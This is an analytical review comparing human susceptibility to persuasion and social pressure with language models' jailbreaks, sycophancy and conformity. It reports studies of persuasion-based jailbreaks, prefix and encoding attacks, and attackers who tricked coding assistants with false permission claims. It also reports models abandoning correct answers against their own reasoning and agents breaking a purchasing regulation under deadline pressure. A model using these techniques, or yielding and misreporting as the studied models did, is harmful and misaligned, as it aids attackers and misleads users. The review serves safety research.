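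The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups such appeals under seven principles. People defer to experts and officials (authority) and try to act consistently with what they have already said or done (commitment). They are more willing to help someone they like (liking) or someone who has done them a favour (reciprocity). They want things more when time or supplies are short (scarcity), copy what similar people do (social proof), and favour members of their own family or group (unity). These habits usually serve people well, since experts tend to know more than other people, but a trickster exploits them by faking the cue, for example by posing as an expert.

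In 2024 Zeng and colleagues rewrote harmful requests using forty persuasion techniques, and the models of the time answered more of them. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) found that appeals to logic worked best. The later experiments by Meincke and colleagues are more useful for a comparison with people, because every persuasive prompt has a matched control.

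### Seven principles and three models

Meincke, Cialdini and five colleagues wrote the main study, from May 2026. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. They asked each model how to make six regulated substances, and ran every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type (persuasive or control) 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

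Newer models often give part of an answer, so the researchers used three ratings. A refusal counted as no compliance. An answer that named ingredients but left out key details, such as quantities or temperatures, counted as partial compliance, and one that included such details counted as full compliance. Another AI model rated the conversations. Two people also rated a sample of 70, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's. The ratings do not show whether the instructions would have worked.

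Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. These figures appear to include partial answers, since *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes them as the share of conversations in which models complied "in some capacity". Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

The last column of the table compares each persuasive prompt with the plain question, which was the control prompt for commitment and succeeded 47% of the time.

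| Principle | Control | With the principle | Lift (points) | Compared with the plain question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | +36 | +36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | +22 | −2 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | +19 | +29 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | +10 | −12 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | +9 | +16 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | +7 | −21 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | +7 | −16 |

### What an attacker would gain

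The lift is positive for every principle, so the social cue matters when the rest of the prompt stays much the same. But four of the seven persuasive prompts did worse than the plain question, and the one that used flattery did much worse. On average, the persuasive prompts beat the plain question by only about four points.

Jordan's experiment on refused requests had the same problem with baselines, probably because the controls contained more than a question. Some described a stranger approaching with a request, which may have made the models more suspicious, and the persuasive version then removed part of that suspicion. The control for social proof presented the subject as ordinary university coursework, which may be why it already succeeded 57% of the time. The controls' success rates differed by up to 38 points, slightly more than the largest lift, although none was supposed to contain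 a principle of persuasion.

Several prompts also set a fictional scene. To test unity, the researchers had the model play a student and changed the person asking from a stranger to the student's sister. This raised Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. The scene was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. But the user never claimed to be the model's sister, and a model continuing the story may write the help a student would plausibly give a sister without being persuaded of anything. The test of authority had a similar scene, in which either a famous scientist or a stranger asked the question. Both tests therefore overlap with role-play jailbreaks, whereas a confidence trickster has to make the victim believe something about the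 real world.

The choice of substances also made an effect easier to find. The researchers piloted every candidate and picked six that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This is a sensible way to detect an influence, but it means the 16-point lift was measured on requests that the models already handled inconsistently. The lift is weak evidence about requests that they firmly refuse.

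In an earlier pilot with GPT-4o, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025, *Call Me A Jerk*) tested 49 combinations of a request and a persuasion principle. The model always complied in 12 of these, even without persuasion, and never complied in 10, with or without persuasion. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

Jordan also found a limit to asking for too much first. The tactic had helped with Claude Opus 5 when the smaller request was for a critical opinion, but it lowered compliance by 13.3 points on requests from public tests that Opus 5 sometimes refused. Those requests were mostly for something usable, such as instructions or code. Changing the request had a far greater effect than the tactic. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, models answered 263 of them every time. This is hardly a jailbreak, since the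 user gets less, but it suggests that the content of a request can matter more than the persuasion used.

### Imitating people

The effect was larger in the team's earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, an older model that did not reason before answering. Across 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. When they added five more requests of the same two kinds, the average increase fell to about 28 percentage points.

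Some of these changes came from a very small social cue. Compliance with the drug request was 95.2% when the user said a famous AI developer had recommended the model, and 4.7% when the user said the recommendation came from an unknown person with no knowledge of AI. This is strong evidence that a name can affect a model much as it might affect a person.

But wording with no obvious persuasive force could have just as large an effect. GPT-4o mini complied with the plain drug request 0.7% of the time, but with the control for liking, a friendly message that did not flatter the model, it complied 99.9% of the time. Flattery could hardly raise that rate. People respond to politeness too, but it is hard to imagine a friendly opening getting a pharmacist to reveal almost every time what they would otherwise almost never reveal.

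Meincke and colleagues think that models learn these habits from human writing and human raters, though they say they do not know exactly why persuasion works. Persuasion still worked on models that reasoned before answering, and the researchers infer that the weakness comes from something more basic than that reasoning. However, they did not test the same models with reasoning turned off, so they cannot tell how much reasoning protected the models. Persuasion had a larger effect in the earlier study, but that study used an older model and an easier request, and either could explain the difference.

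Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the user says a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits particularly well with the explanation that models learn these responses from human text, which contains far more examples of people following other people than of anyone following an AI. But a model might also reasonably treat people's opinions as better evidence of what is acceptable, so the result does not prove that it is copying a social habit.

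The earlier experiment complicates this picture. GPT-4o mini agreed to insult the user 95.8% of the time after the user said that 92% of language models had done so, and 90.4% of the time when the user said 8%. The difference is small but statistically reliable, so at least one model responded to what other AIs had supposedly done. The two results are hard to compare because Meincke and Shapiro did not give figures for the later observation.

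Models also resembled people in how they responded to obvious manipulation. Some wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro said that compliance fell sharply when a model noticed a tactic. Similarly, Jordan cites studies in which negotiators who recognised a sales tactic trusted the other side less.

Because of this resistance, the researchers had to make some prompts subtler for newer models, for example by placing a time limit among routine technical details so that it did not look like pressure. The nine-point lift for scarcity therefore comes from a disguised version of the tactic. An ordinary user who told the model to hurry might have gained nothing or even lowered the chance of an answer.

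The available experiments cannot properly test whether the same tactics work best on people and on models, because each principle's effect depends heavily on how the researchers worded it. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam had an AI system rewrite 520 harmful requests according to each of Cialdini's principles and tried the rewritten requests on six open models. The principles ranked differently on each model. Authority was the most effective principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective on Llama 3. Reciprocity was the least effective on the other five models.

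Their success rates also overstate the effect of persuasion. On the model Vicuna, the original requests succeeded 19.4% of the time and the persuasive ones 71.7%. But the researchers counted a persuasive attack as successful if any of its seven versions worked, while the original request had only one chance. Seven independent attempts with a 19.4% chance each would succeed at least once about 78% of the time, even if persuasion had no effect. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so repetition probably explains less than this. Repetition also cannot easily explain the rise for Phi-4 from 0.8% to 29.4%, because seven independent attempts would reach only about 5%.

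### Foot-in-the-door on people and models

Commitment increased compliance the most in the main study. The researchers first asked the model about an easier substance and, after it answered, asked about the one they wanted. This is the foot-in-the-door technique, which the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested in classic experiments published in 1966.

In their first experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, to answer a few questions about household products. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their home, counting and classifying everything they had. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* gives the results:

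| First call | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| Asked the questions, if the woman agreed | 52.8% |
| Asked for agreement but did not ask the questions | 33.3% |
| Described the organisation and survey without a request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

Only about two-thirds of the women who received the small request agreed to it, and none of those who refused it accepted the visit later. Freedman and Fraser rightly included the refusers in the percentages. The women who agreed to the first request were probably more cooperative to begin with, so counting only them would have made the tactic look stronger than it was.

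In the second experiment, someone asked residents either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front garden. Among residents first asked to display a small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. The average was 47% for the other three first requests and below 20% for people who had received no first request. A small request could therefore make people more likely to agree to a large one two weeks later, even when the two requests came from different people and concerned different causes.

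Later researchers have found much smaller effects. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household experiment in Poland and Ukraine. The tactic worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They add that pooled studies tend to show a weak effect and that nobody has matched the original effect size. People in 2013 may have been less willing to let strangers into their homes, regardless of any earlier request.

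A tactic with a modest effect on people therefore had the largest effect on models. This counts against the view that jailbreaks exploit an exaggerated human weakness, unless something besides commitment contributed to the effect. In the conversations that used the tactic, but not in the controls, the model had already explained how to make something similar. It could have learned from that answer what kind of response came next, much as it does from the examples in a many-shot jailbreak. One example would have little effect in most many-shot attacks, but this one was the model's own answer to a closely related question.

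Some other results support this explanation. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam put each appeal into a single message, so their commitment appeal had no earlier answer from the model to build on. It ranked fifth or sixth out of seven on all six models. The models and requests differed from those in the main study, but commitment seems to lose much of its advantage when it exists only in the wording of the prompt.

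In Jordan's experiment, answering a harmless factual question first lowered all nine models' compliance with a later request, by 17.8 points on average. GPT-5 mini's compliance, for example, fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. The nine models included the three that Meincke and colleagues tested. The question was on the same topic as the later request, yet it had the opposite effect to Freedman and Fraser's small requests, which increased people's agreement even when they concerned another cause. The comparison is imperfect because answering a factual question is not much of a favour, but it suggests that a model needs to have given the right kind of earlier answer to become more cooperative, while a person may need only to have been asked to help.

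A model's earlier refusals may also affect its later replies. Jordan cites tests in several languages in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall, but only 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Part of this difference probably arises because models are more likely to refuse more dangerous requests at every stage. But other researchers have made attacks less successful by inserting refusals that the model never wrote, an effect that is harder to explain as consistency with its own past decisions.

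A better experiment could show the model the same easy question and answer in three forms, as its own earlier reply, as a reply from another assistant, and as a passage in a document. If commitment causes the effect, the model's own reply should raise compliance much more than the other two. In the reciprocity prompts, the user supplied instructions for an easier substance as a gift, and compliance reached only 31%, compared with 83% after the model had written such instructions itself. This suggests that having related information in the context is not enough, and that it matters whether the assistant supplied it. Commitment could explain this, but so could learning from an example of how the assistant behaves.

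### What real attackers wrote

Laboratory studies show what can influence a model, but not what people do when they try to misuse one. *Keep going bro you've got this*, from August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, describes records from users of several AI coding tools, including people who wrote malicious software, ran criminal campaigns or looked for security flaws. Cisco Talos found some of the conversations because the attackers had accidentally left them exposed online.

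The attackers usually got the model to comply just by saying they had permission, and none of them had to prove it. Many claimed to own the equipment they wanted to attack. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a programme that pays people to report security flaws.

Some attackers split a suspicious job into harmless-looking parts and gave them to the model in separate sessions. An impostor does much the same by getting one innocent detail from each of several employees, none of whom sees the whole plan. Other attackers saved blanket permissions in files that the model would read later, so clearing the conversation did not remove them.

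In one case, the operator of a bulk email system wanted to notify tens of millions of addresses of a change to the recipient's account. Some of the addresses seemed to come from other companies' customer lists. The model objected that many of the recipients had no account and that the scheme was close to phishing. The operator argued that the scheme was legal, and the model conceded part of the legal point but kept its main objection.

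Then the operator said that the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. The model reversed its position and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested that the names of other companies in the data were only internal labels, an innocent explanation that the operator had not offered and that his own descriptions of the data contradicted. Talos found that the website had a history, going back to 2009, of collecting people's address books and sending invitations to contacts who had never signed up.

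The argument about the law was meant to change how the model judged the scheme, and it mostly failed. The false claim about the addresses misled the model about the facts without changing how it judged them. If the recipients really had been willing customers, writing to them might have been reasonable. The model was therefore deceived in much the same way as the bank clerk who believes the caller is the head of finance.

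In another case, the false story stopped working. A man who said he was testing his home network got a model to build software for flooding a target with internet traffic. The model later began to object, apparently as signs emerged that he controlled nearly 2,000 other devices, including Android televisions. He said the devices were simulations, but the model kept objecting. By then it had given him the basic software.

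These records cannot show how often a claim of permission works. They come only from attackers who carelessly exposed them, and Talos does not report how many attempts failed. There was also no comparison without the claim, so some models might have helped anyway. Even so, the records show that people attacking real targets often used an ordinary pretext, which is much closer to a confidence trick than the flattery and fictional relatives in the laboratory prompts.

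### Claims a model cannot check

Security workers have legitimate reasons to ask models for many of the same things criminals ask for. They look for flaws in software and, with permission, attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. Nick Biasini of Talos said this puts models in "a tough spot", according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). A model that refused all such requests would be useless to security workers.

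The model usually has only the user's word for whether they are an honest tester or a criminal. A request for a contract or an employee number would only produce more text, which an attacker could also invent. The manager in Mount Washington was in a similar position while on the phone, because nearly everything she knew about the caller came from him. But she could call someone else, and eventually did, whereas a model in an ordinary chat has no way to contact anyone else.

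A model that can't verify a claim can still consider what would happen if it believed everyone who made it. Suppose 1,000 people say they have permission to test a system, of whom 990 are honest and ten are attackers. Helping them all is worthwhile if each attack does less than 99 times as much harm as an honest user gains. If an attack could do far more harm than that, the model should refuse even though nearly everyone is honest. A claim of permission can therefore be a good enough reason to explain a common software flaw, but not to help build a weapon.

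The models could have avoided some of the failures in the Talos records even without being able to check identity. In the email case, the model already had data that contradicted the operator's story, and it explained the contradiction away. People make the same mistake when they interpret new facts to fit a story they have accepted. A model with web access could also have searched for the site's history.

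AI companies can also verify users outside the conversation. A company could confirm that someone works for a security firm and pass that information to the model through its standing instructions, which the user cannot edit. This would be the closest equivalent to calling the police station on a known number. It would stop someone from gaining access just by typing a false claim, but not an attacker who had taken over a real customer's account. According to Axios, Cisco found signs that some of the attackers were already using stolen business accounts.

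## Repeated challenge and group pressure on people and models

Most jailbreak experiments involve harmful requests, so the results depend on both the pressure and the model's refusal training. Researchers can separate the two by using tasks that no model has been trained to refuse. If a model answers a geography question correctly and then changes its answer because someone objects, refusal training explains little of the change. These tasks also allow a closer comparison with people, who have faced many of the same pressures in laboratories and at work.

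### Disputing a correct answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when it has a better answer. A simple test is to ask a question and then dispute the answer without giving a reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites early research in which sycophancy grew with model size and with training on human feedback, partly because the people who rated answers rewarded agreement.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong, by asking whether the model was sure, so the challenge gave no information about the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B on 1,000 questions, with counts calculated from Lee's percentages.

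| | Reply of up to 96 tokens | Reply of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 658 | 660 |
| Right answers abandoned | 55 | 90 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 42 | 147 |
| Right at the end | 645 | 717 |

The "shift" score on Gudjonsson's scale would count all these changes as giving way to criticism. By that measure, the model became more suggestible when it had room to reason, although its answers improved. Lee shows that a challenge raises accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. The same challenge is therefore more likely to lower the accuracy of a model that is nearly always right. With long replies, Qwen3 4B's initial accuracy was 66%, below its threshold of 76%.

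These results come from small models, and the benefit may not be general. *Not One Belief* reports that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. Uncertainty does not fully explain why models give in to challenges. With long replies, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

Models can also resist changing their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models about the latitudes of cities and then told them what another model had supposedly answered. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. People similarly tend to favour an option because they have already chosen it. But the same models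 also gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified.

### Twenty-five turns with a mistaken user

Interrogators rarely stop after one objection. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a confident, mistaken user. It began with a question that assumed something false, such as a wrong fact or a stereotype, then argued for up to 24 more turns, adapting each message to the tested model's last reply. The researchers counted a collapse only when the tested model itself asserted the false claim without qualification.

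| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include between two and eight questions per hundred that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, although a person who checked 100 replies agreed with 88% of its verdicts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Even so, the results show that capable models from 2026 often abandoned a correct answer, and that a five-turn test would have missed many of the failures.

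DeepSeek, for example, correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, while the user insisted that the lights weigh the cars. The model gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports the same pattern over eight rounds of pressure and finds that it is the most common failure in models that reason well.

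These models are more like the Central Park teenagers, who knew their confessions were false, than like Peter Reilly, who came to doubt his own memory. But the teenagers confessed because they wanted to go home. A model has no comparable reason to end the conversation, and its written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer. The similarity is therefore that the reply differs from the reasoning, which doesn't establish a shared motive.

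Reasoning did not reliably prevent models from giving in. Tang and colleagues compared two versions of the small model Olmo 3 7B, one of them trained to reason before answering. By the last turn, both had given in on about nine in ten false factual claims. On stereotypes, the reasoning version gave in 62% of the time, compared with 44% for the other version.

### Asch's experiment and the models that know about it

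In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer spoke. Volunteers went along with the wrong answer 32% to 37% of the time, depending on the source. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the effect reached its full strength with only three opponents, and even people who never gave in often felt the need to explain why they disagreed.

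Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a text version of the Asch conformity experiment on three open-weight models. Each model read five scripted wrong answers before giving its own answer. In one condition the instructions described the task as routine, and in another they told the model it was taking part in an Asch replication. Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, so that the model could not rely on memory of the textbook task. Some instructions added that the model was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony.

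| Model | Lines, experiment not named | Lines, named | Symbols, named | Lines, named, told to value harmony | Symbols, named, told to value harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | 96.7% | 85.8% |

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the models almost never followed the group. Naming it raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity to more than twice the human rate. In some of these answers, the model stated the correct line but then chose the group's answer.

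This looks like a model acting out descriptions of conformity from its training text. Asch's experiment appears in many textbooks, and models train on such text. In Orne's terms, the name of the experiment is an unusually blatant demand characteristic, and gpt-oss-120B behaved like a simulating subject who overacts. Llama 3.3 70B also fits the explanation, because its conformity nearly disappeared when symbols replaced the lines, which suggests that it depended on the familiar version of the task.

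A simpler explanation is that the word "conformity" worked as an instruction to conform. A false label, such as telling the model that the line task was a study of something else, would help separate the two explanations, but Bose did not try one. Telling a model to value group harmony is also close to an instruction to conform. Naming the experiment alone affected only one of the three models, and Bose ran all three through a single provider with the same sampling settings.

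The zeros are also hard to interpret. A model might recognise the famous set-up even when it isn't named, and resist because it has learned that the group is wrong. In any repeat of a well-known experiment, prior knowledge could produce or prevent the published result. Orne could choose students who had not heard what he was testing, but a capable model that was not trained on text about Asch is hard to find.

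### Groups with a more plausible answer

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using unfamiliar questions and leaving the experiment unnamed. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested twelve open-weight models on nine tasks, including line lengths, science questions and logic puzzles. They took only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, then showed it the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned first. They did so most often on the tasks that were hardest for models. People also conform more when Asch's lines are closer in length, presumably because the group's answer is then better evidence.

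In Asch's experiment, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such drop in models. With one ally among the seven participants, the models' average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, but many of the smaller ones mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the participants who gave it had lost or nearly lost their majority.

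Models did resemble people in conforming more to their own group than to another. In a human study from 1990, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. Soffer and colleagues told models that they were in Group Blue, a meaningless label. Conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the majority was also Blue and fell to 4.2% when it was Green. Reasoning before answering removed most of this effect.

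The newest models follow a group much more readily when its answer is reasonable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill a gap in a sentence 100 times each to find out which words each model preferred and how strongly. They then offered each model a choice between words, with and without other participants who all picked the less favoured one.

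When a group of ten participants chose a word that the model sometimes used, the model's use of it rose by 49 percentage points. The increase was 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. As with people, a few participants produced most of the effect, and going from five to ten changed little.

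These results need not contradict Bose's zeros. In a line-matching task, a wrong answer is plainly wrong, but a gap in a sentence may have several good answers, so following others is often sensible. Asch's experiment became famous because people denied what they could see, and the newest models show little sign of doing that.

### Auditors, clients and career offers

An auditor checks a company's accounts and has to resist people who want different figures. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had eight models act as senior associates at an audit firm. Some models ran with different amounts of reasoning, making twelve settings in total. In each case, the client had set aside less money for likely losses than the audit team expected. In one, the client had recorded $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the team expected about $1.95 million.

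The model first made its own estimate. Someone then called it too high or too low, without offering evidence, and asked the model to reconsider. The objection came from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. A neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate served as the control. Wang analysed 9,050 of the model's second answers and measured how far each had moved, as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's.

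Pressure from the partner reliably changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings, and pressure from the colleague or the outside reviewer did so in seven. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, raised its estimate by 30% of the gap when the partner called it too low and lowered it by 20% when the partner called it too high. The same objections from the client's finance chief did not change its estimate. The GPT-6 models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates to suit the client, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials.

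| Source of pressure | Human auditors in earlier studies | Models in Wang's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | More willing to approve accounts with serious errors | Moved in every setting; the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 almost always towards the more cautious figure |
| Colleague | No reliable effect on approval | Moved in eleven of twelve settings |
| Client | Proposed smaller corrections, within limits | Mostly did not move towards the client's figure |
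| Career reward | Expected to increase yielding, but recent results are mixed | Moved less |

For the last row, the partner mentioned an upcoming promotion round in which the model was the favourite, or the finance chief mentioned a job at the client's company. Wang compared these messages with others of similar length that mentioned something irrelevant, such as a meeting room. On average, the offers reduced movement by 5.8% of the gap and raised the share of answers that referred the matter to someone senior by 41 percentage points. Models often described the client's job offer as a threat to their independence. Praise may explain part of the result, because both offers also praised the model's work and an earlier message that implied approval without offering anything had reduced movement too.

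The comparison with people is indirect, because Wang did not test human auditors on these cases. The earlier studies used other tasks, and some asked auditors to approve an error instead of disputing their estimate. The models' behaviour is still hard to explain as a copy of human weakness, because job offers tempt people who want jobs, and a model has no career.

Another possible explanation is that the models' training data included the profession's rules, just as it included descriptions of Asch's experiments. Those rules list employment with a client as a threat to independence. Wang's instructions did not mention independence, but a client who hints at a job could easily appear in an ethics exam. Training on the rules can't be the whole explanation, because the models often deferred to a colleague's unsupported opinion, which is no more evidence about the accounts than the client's hint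 is. They gave the outside reviewer's opinion about as much weight as the colleague's, so their response seems to have depended on whether the critic had something to gain.

### Fines, deadlines and an office assistant

A client is easier to resist when everyone knows that clients have an interest in the result. In an ordinary office, the pressure to break a rule usually comes from people with understandable reasons. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in a week, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two days.

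When the instructions contained only the requirement, ten of the models obeyed it every time. When the instructions also included the information that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% on Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

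Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a price they could pay instead of an obligation to be on time. The parallel is imperfect because the models also learned that they were unlikely to be caught. Gemini may simply have compared the expected cost of a fine with the savings.

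The researchers also tested pressure from employees, using a version that mentioned the regulation and the small fine without ordering anyone to comply. A deadline was the most effective tactic, reducing compliance to 9% or less on every model. Some models already complied rarely, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, which did so only 8% of the time without any pressure. But gpt-oss-120B, which had complied at least 84% of the time, fell to 9% under a deadline. It still complied 67% of the time when the employee instead claimed the right to overrule the regulation.

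An urgent request can also make people skip a check, as the strip-search caller knew. Here, though, the deadline was partly a practical reason to break the rule, because the certified suppliers took much longer to deliver. The models had also rarely overlooked the rule, since across all the experiments they mentioned it in 96% of the answers that broke it. When an employee later asked the assistant to double-check, it often corrected violations and usually left compliant answers unchanged.

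### How far the word "parahuman" is earned

Meincke and colleagues' term "parahuman" fits some of these results well. Models and people both follow a group more when they are unsure, favour their own group even when only a meaningless label defines it, and become reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. None of this requires a harmful request or a special jailbreak.

Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. Prior spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue, but it made essentially no difference to the model, whether or not Bose named the experiment. The model also differed from people on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. People typically move their estimates about halfway to the number. The number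 had no effect on the model's estimate when the model could already answer the question, but the model adopted it almost completely when the question was about something invented.

People often write about throwing good money after bad, but they also write that it is a mistake. A model can learn the advice as well as the habit, which may explain the missing sunk cost effect. Writing about clients who offer jobs to their auditors may also include both the behaviour and criticism of it. Training on human text therefore does not settle whether a model will copy the behaviour or follow the criticism.

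The results also suggest that models are not more susceptible than people to every kind of social pressure. On questions they could answer alone, the models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed a wrong majority less than half as often as Asch's volunteers. Yet several of the models that Tang and colleagues tested nearly always gave in to one persistent user. "Parahuman" fairly describes particular responses in particular models, but it is a poor guide to which tactic will work on an untested model. Okamoto and colleagues found that average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, even with the same purchasing rule and fines.

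## How a model refuses and how a person refuses

The models in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment probably differed so much because their developers had trained them differently. Refusal training is only a small part of a model's training. Researchers have studied why refusal training fails by comparing successful jailbreaks with similar prompts that do not work, and by examining a model's activations when it refuses.

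### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most widely used explanation, which proposes two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid causing harm, and a jailbreak can make the first two aims conflict with the third. If a user tells the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement, the model may follow this harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal would then be an odd way to continue.

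The other cause is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities that its refusal training did not cover. Pre-training uses far more varied text, including codes and rare languages, while refusal training uses a much smaller set of mostly ordinary requests. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas with 32 harmful requests on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023. Telling GPT-4 to begin with cheerful agreement produced harmful answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with a plain greeting. Forbidding common refusal phrases produced harmful answers to 25%, and reversing that instruction produced none. These controls suggest the content of the instructions mattered, although the first comparison is based on only seven successes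 against two.

Writing the requests in a computer encoding worked on 34% of them with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not understand the question. A more capable model can therefore be easier to jailbreak in some ways. A human parallel is hard to find, because a pharmacist who learns French still knows, when speaking it, which drugs need a prescription. Competing objectives are much more familiar in people. A bank clerk wants to be both helpful and careful, and a fraudster tries to make caution seem rude.

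Training a model against known jailbreaks solved only part of the problem. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak in the study and even refused a harmless question in the same format. But a combination of other techniques succeeded on 84% of the requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself fix either cause.

Later work has mostly kept this explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from tests that combined techniques a model could resist one at a time. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a hypothesis, because researchers do not know exactly why particular jailbreaks succeed.

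### The first words of an answer

Models often refuse in nearly identical words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and about 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Qi and colleagues then tested base models, which had no refusal training. When they began the response with an apology and "I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma 7B. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by refusing rarely goes on to help. Refusal training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the first few words, and it had largely done this in the models they examined. When the researchers began the response with part of a harmful answer instead, the trained models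 continued it more often as the supplied text grew longer, from almost never to more than half the time.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training has this result. Training changes a model most where the model gave the correct next word a low probability. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% but, once the refusal has begun, gives each later word 90%. Training then has 95 percentage points to correct on the first word and only ten on each later word, so it mostly changes the opening. The difference they measured was less extreme. The probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few words of both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at around 50%.

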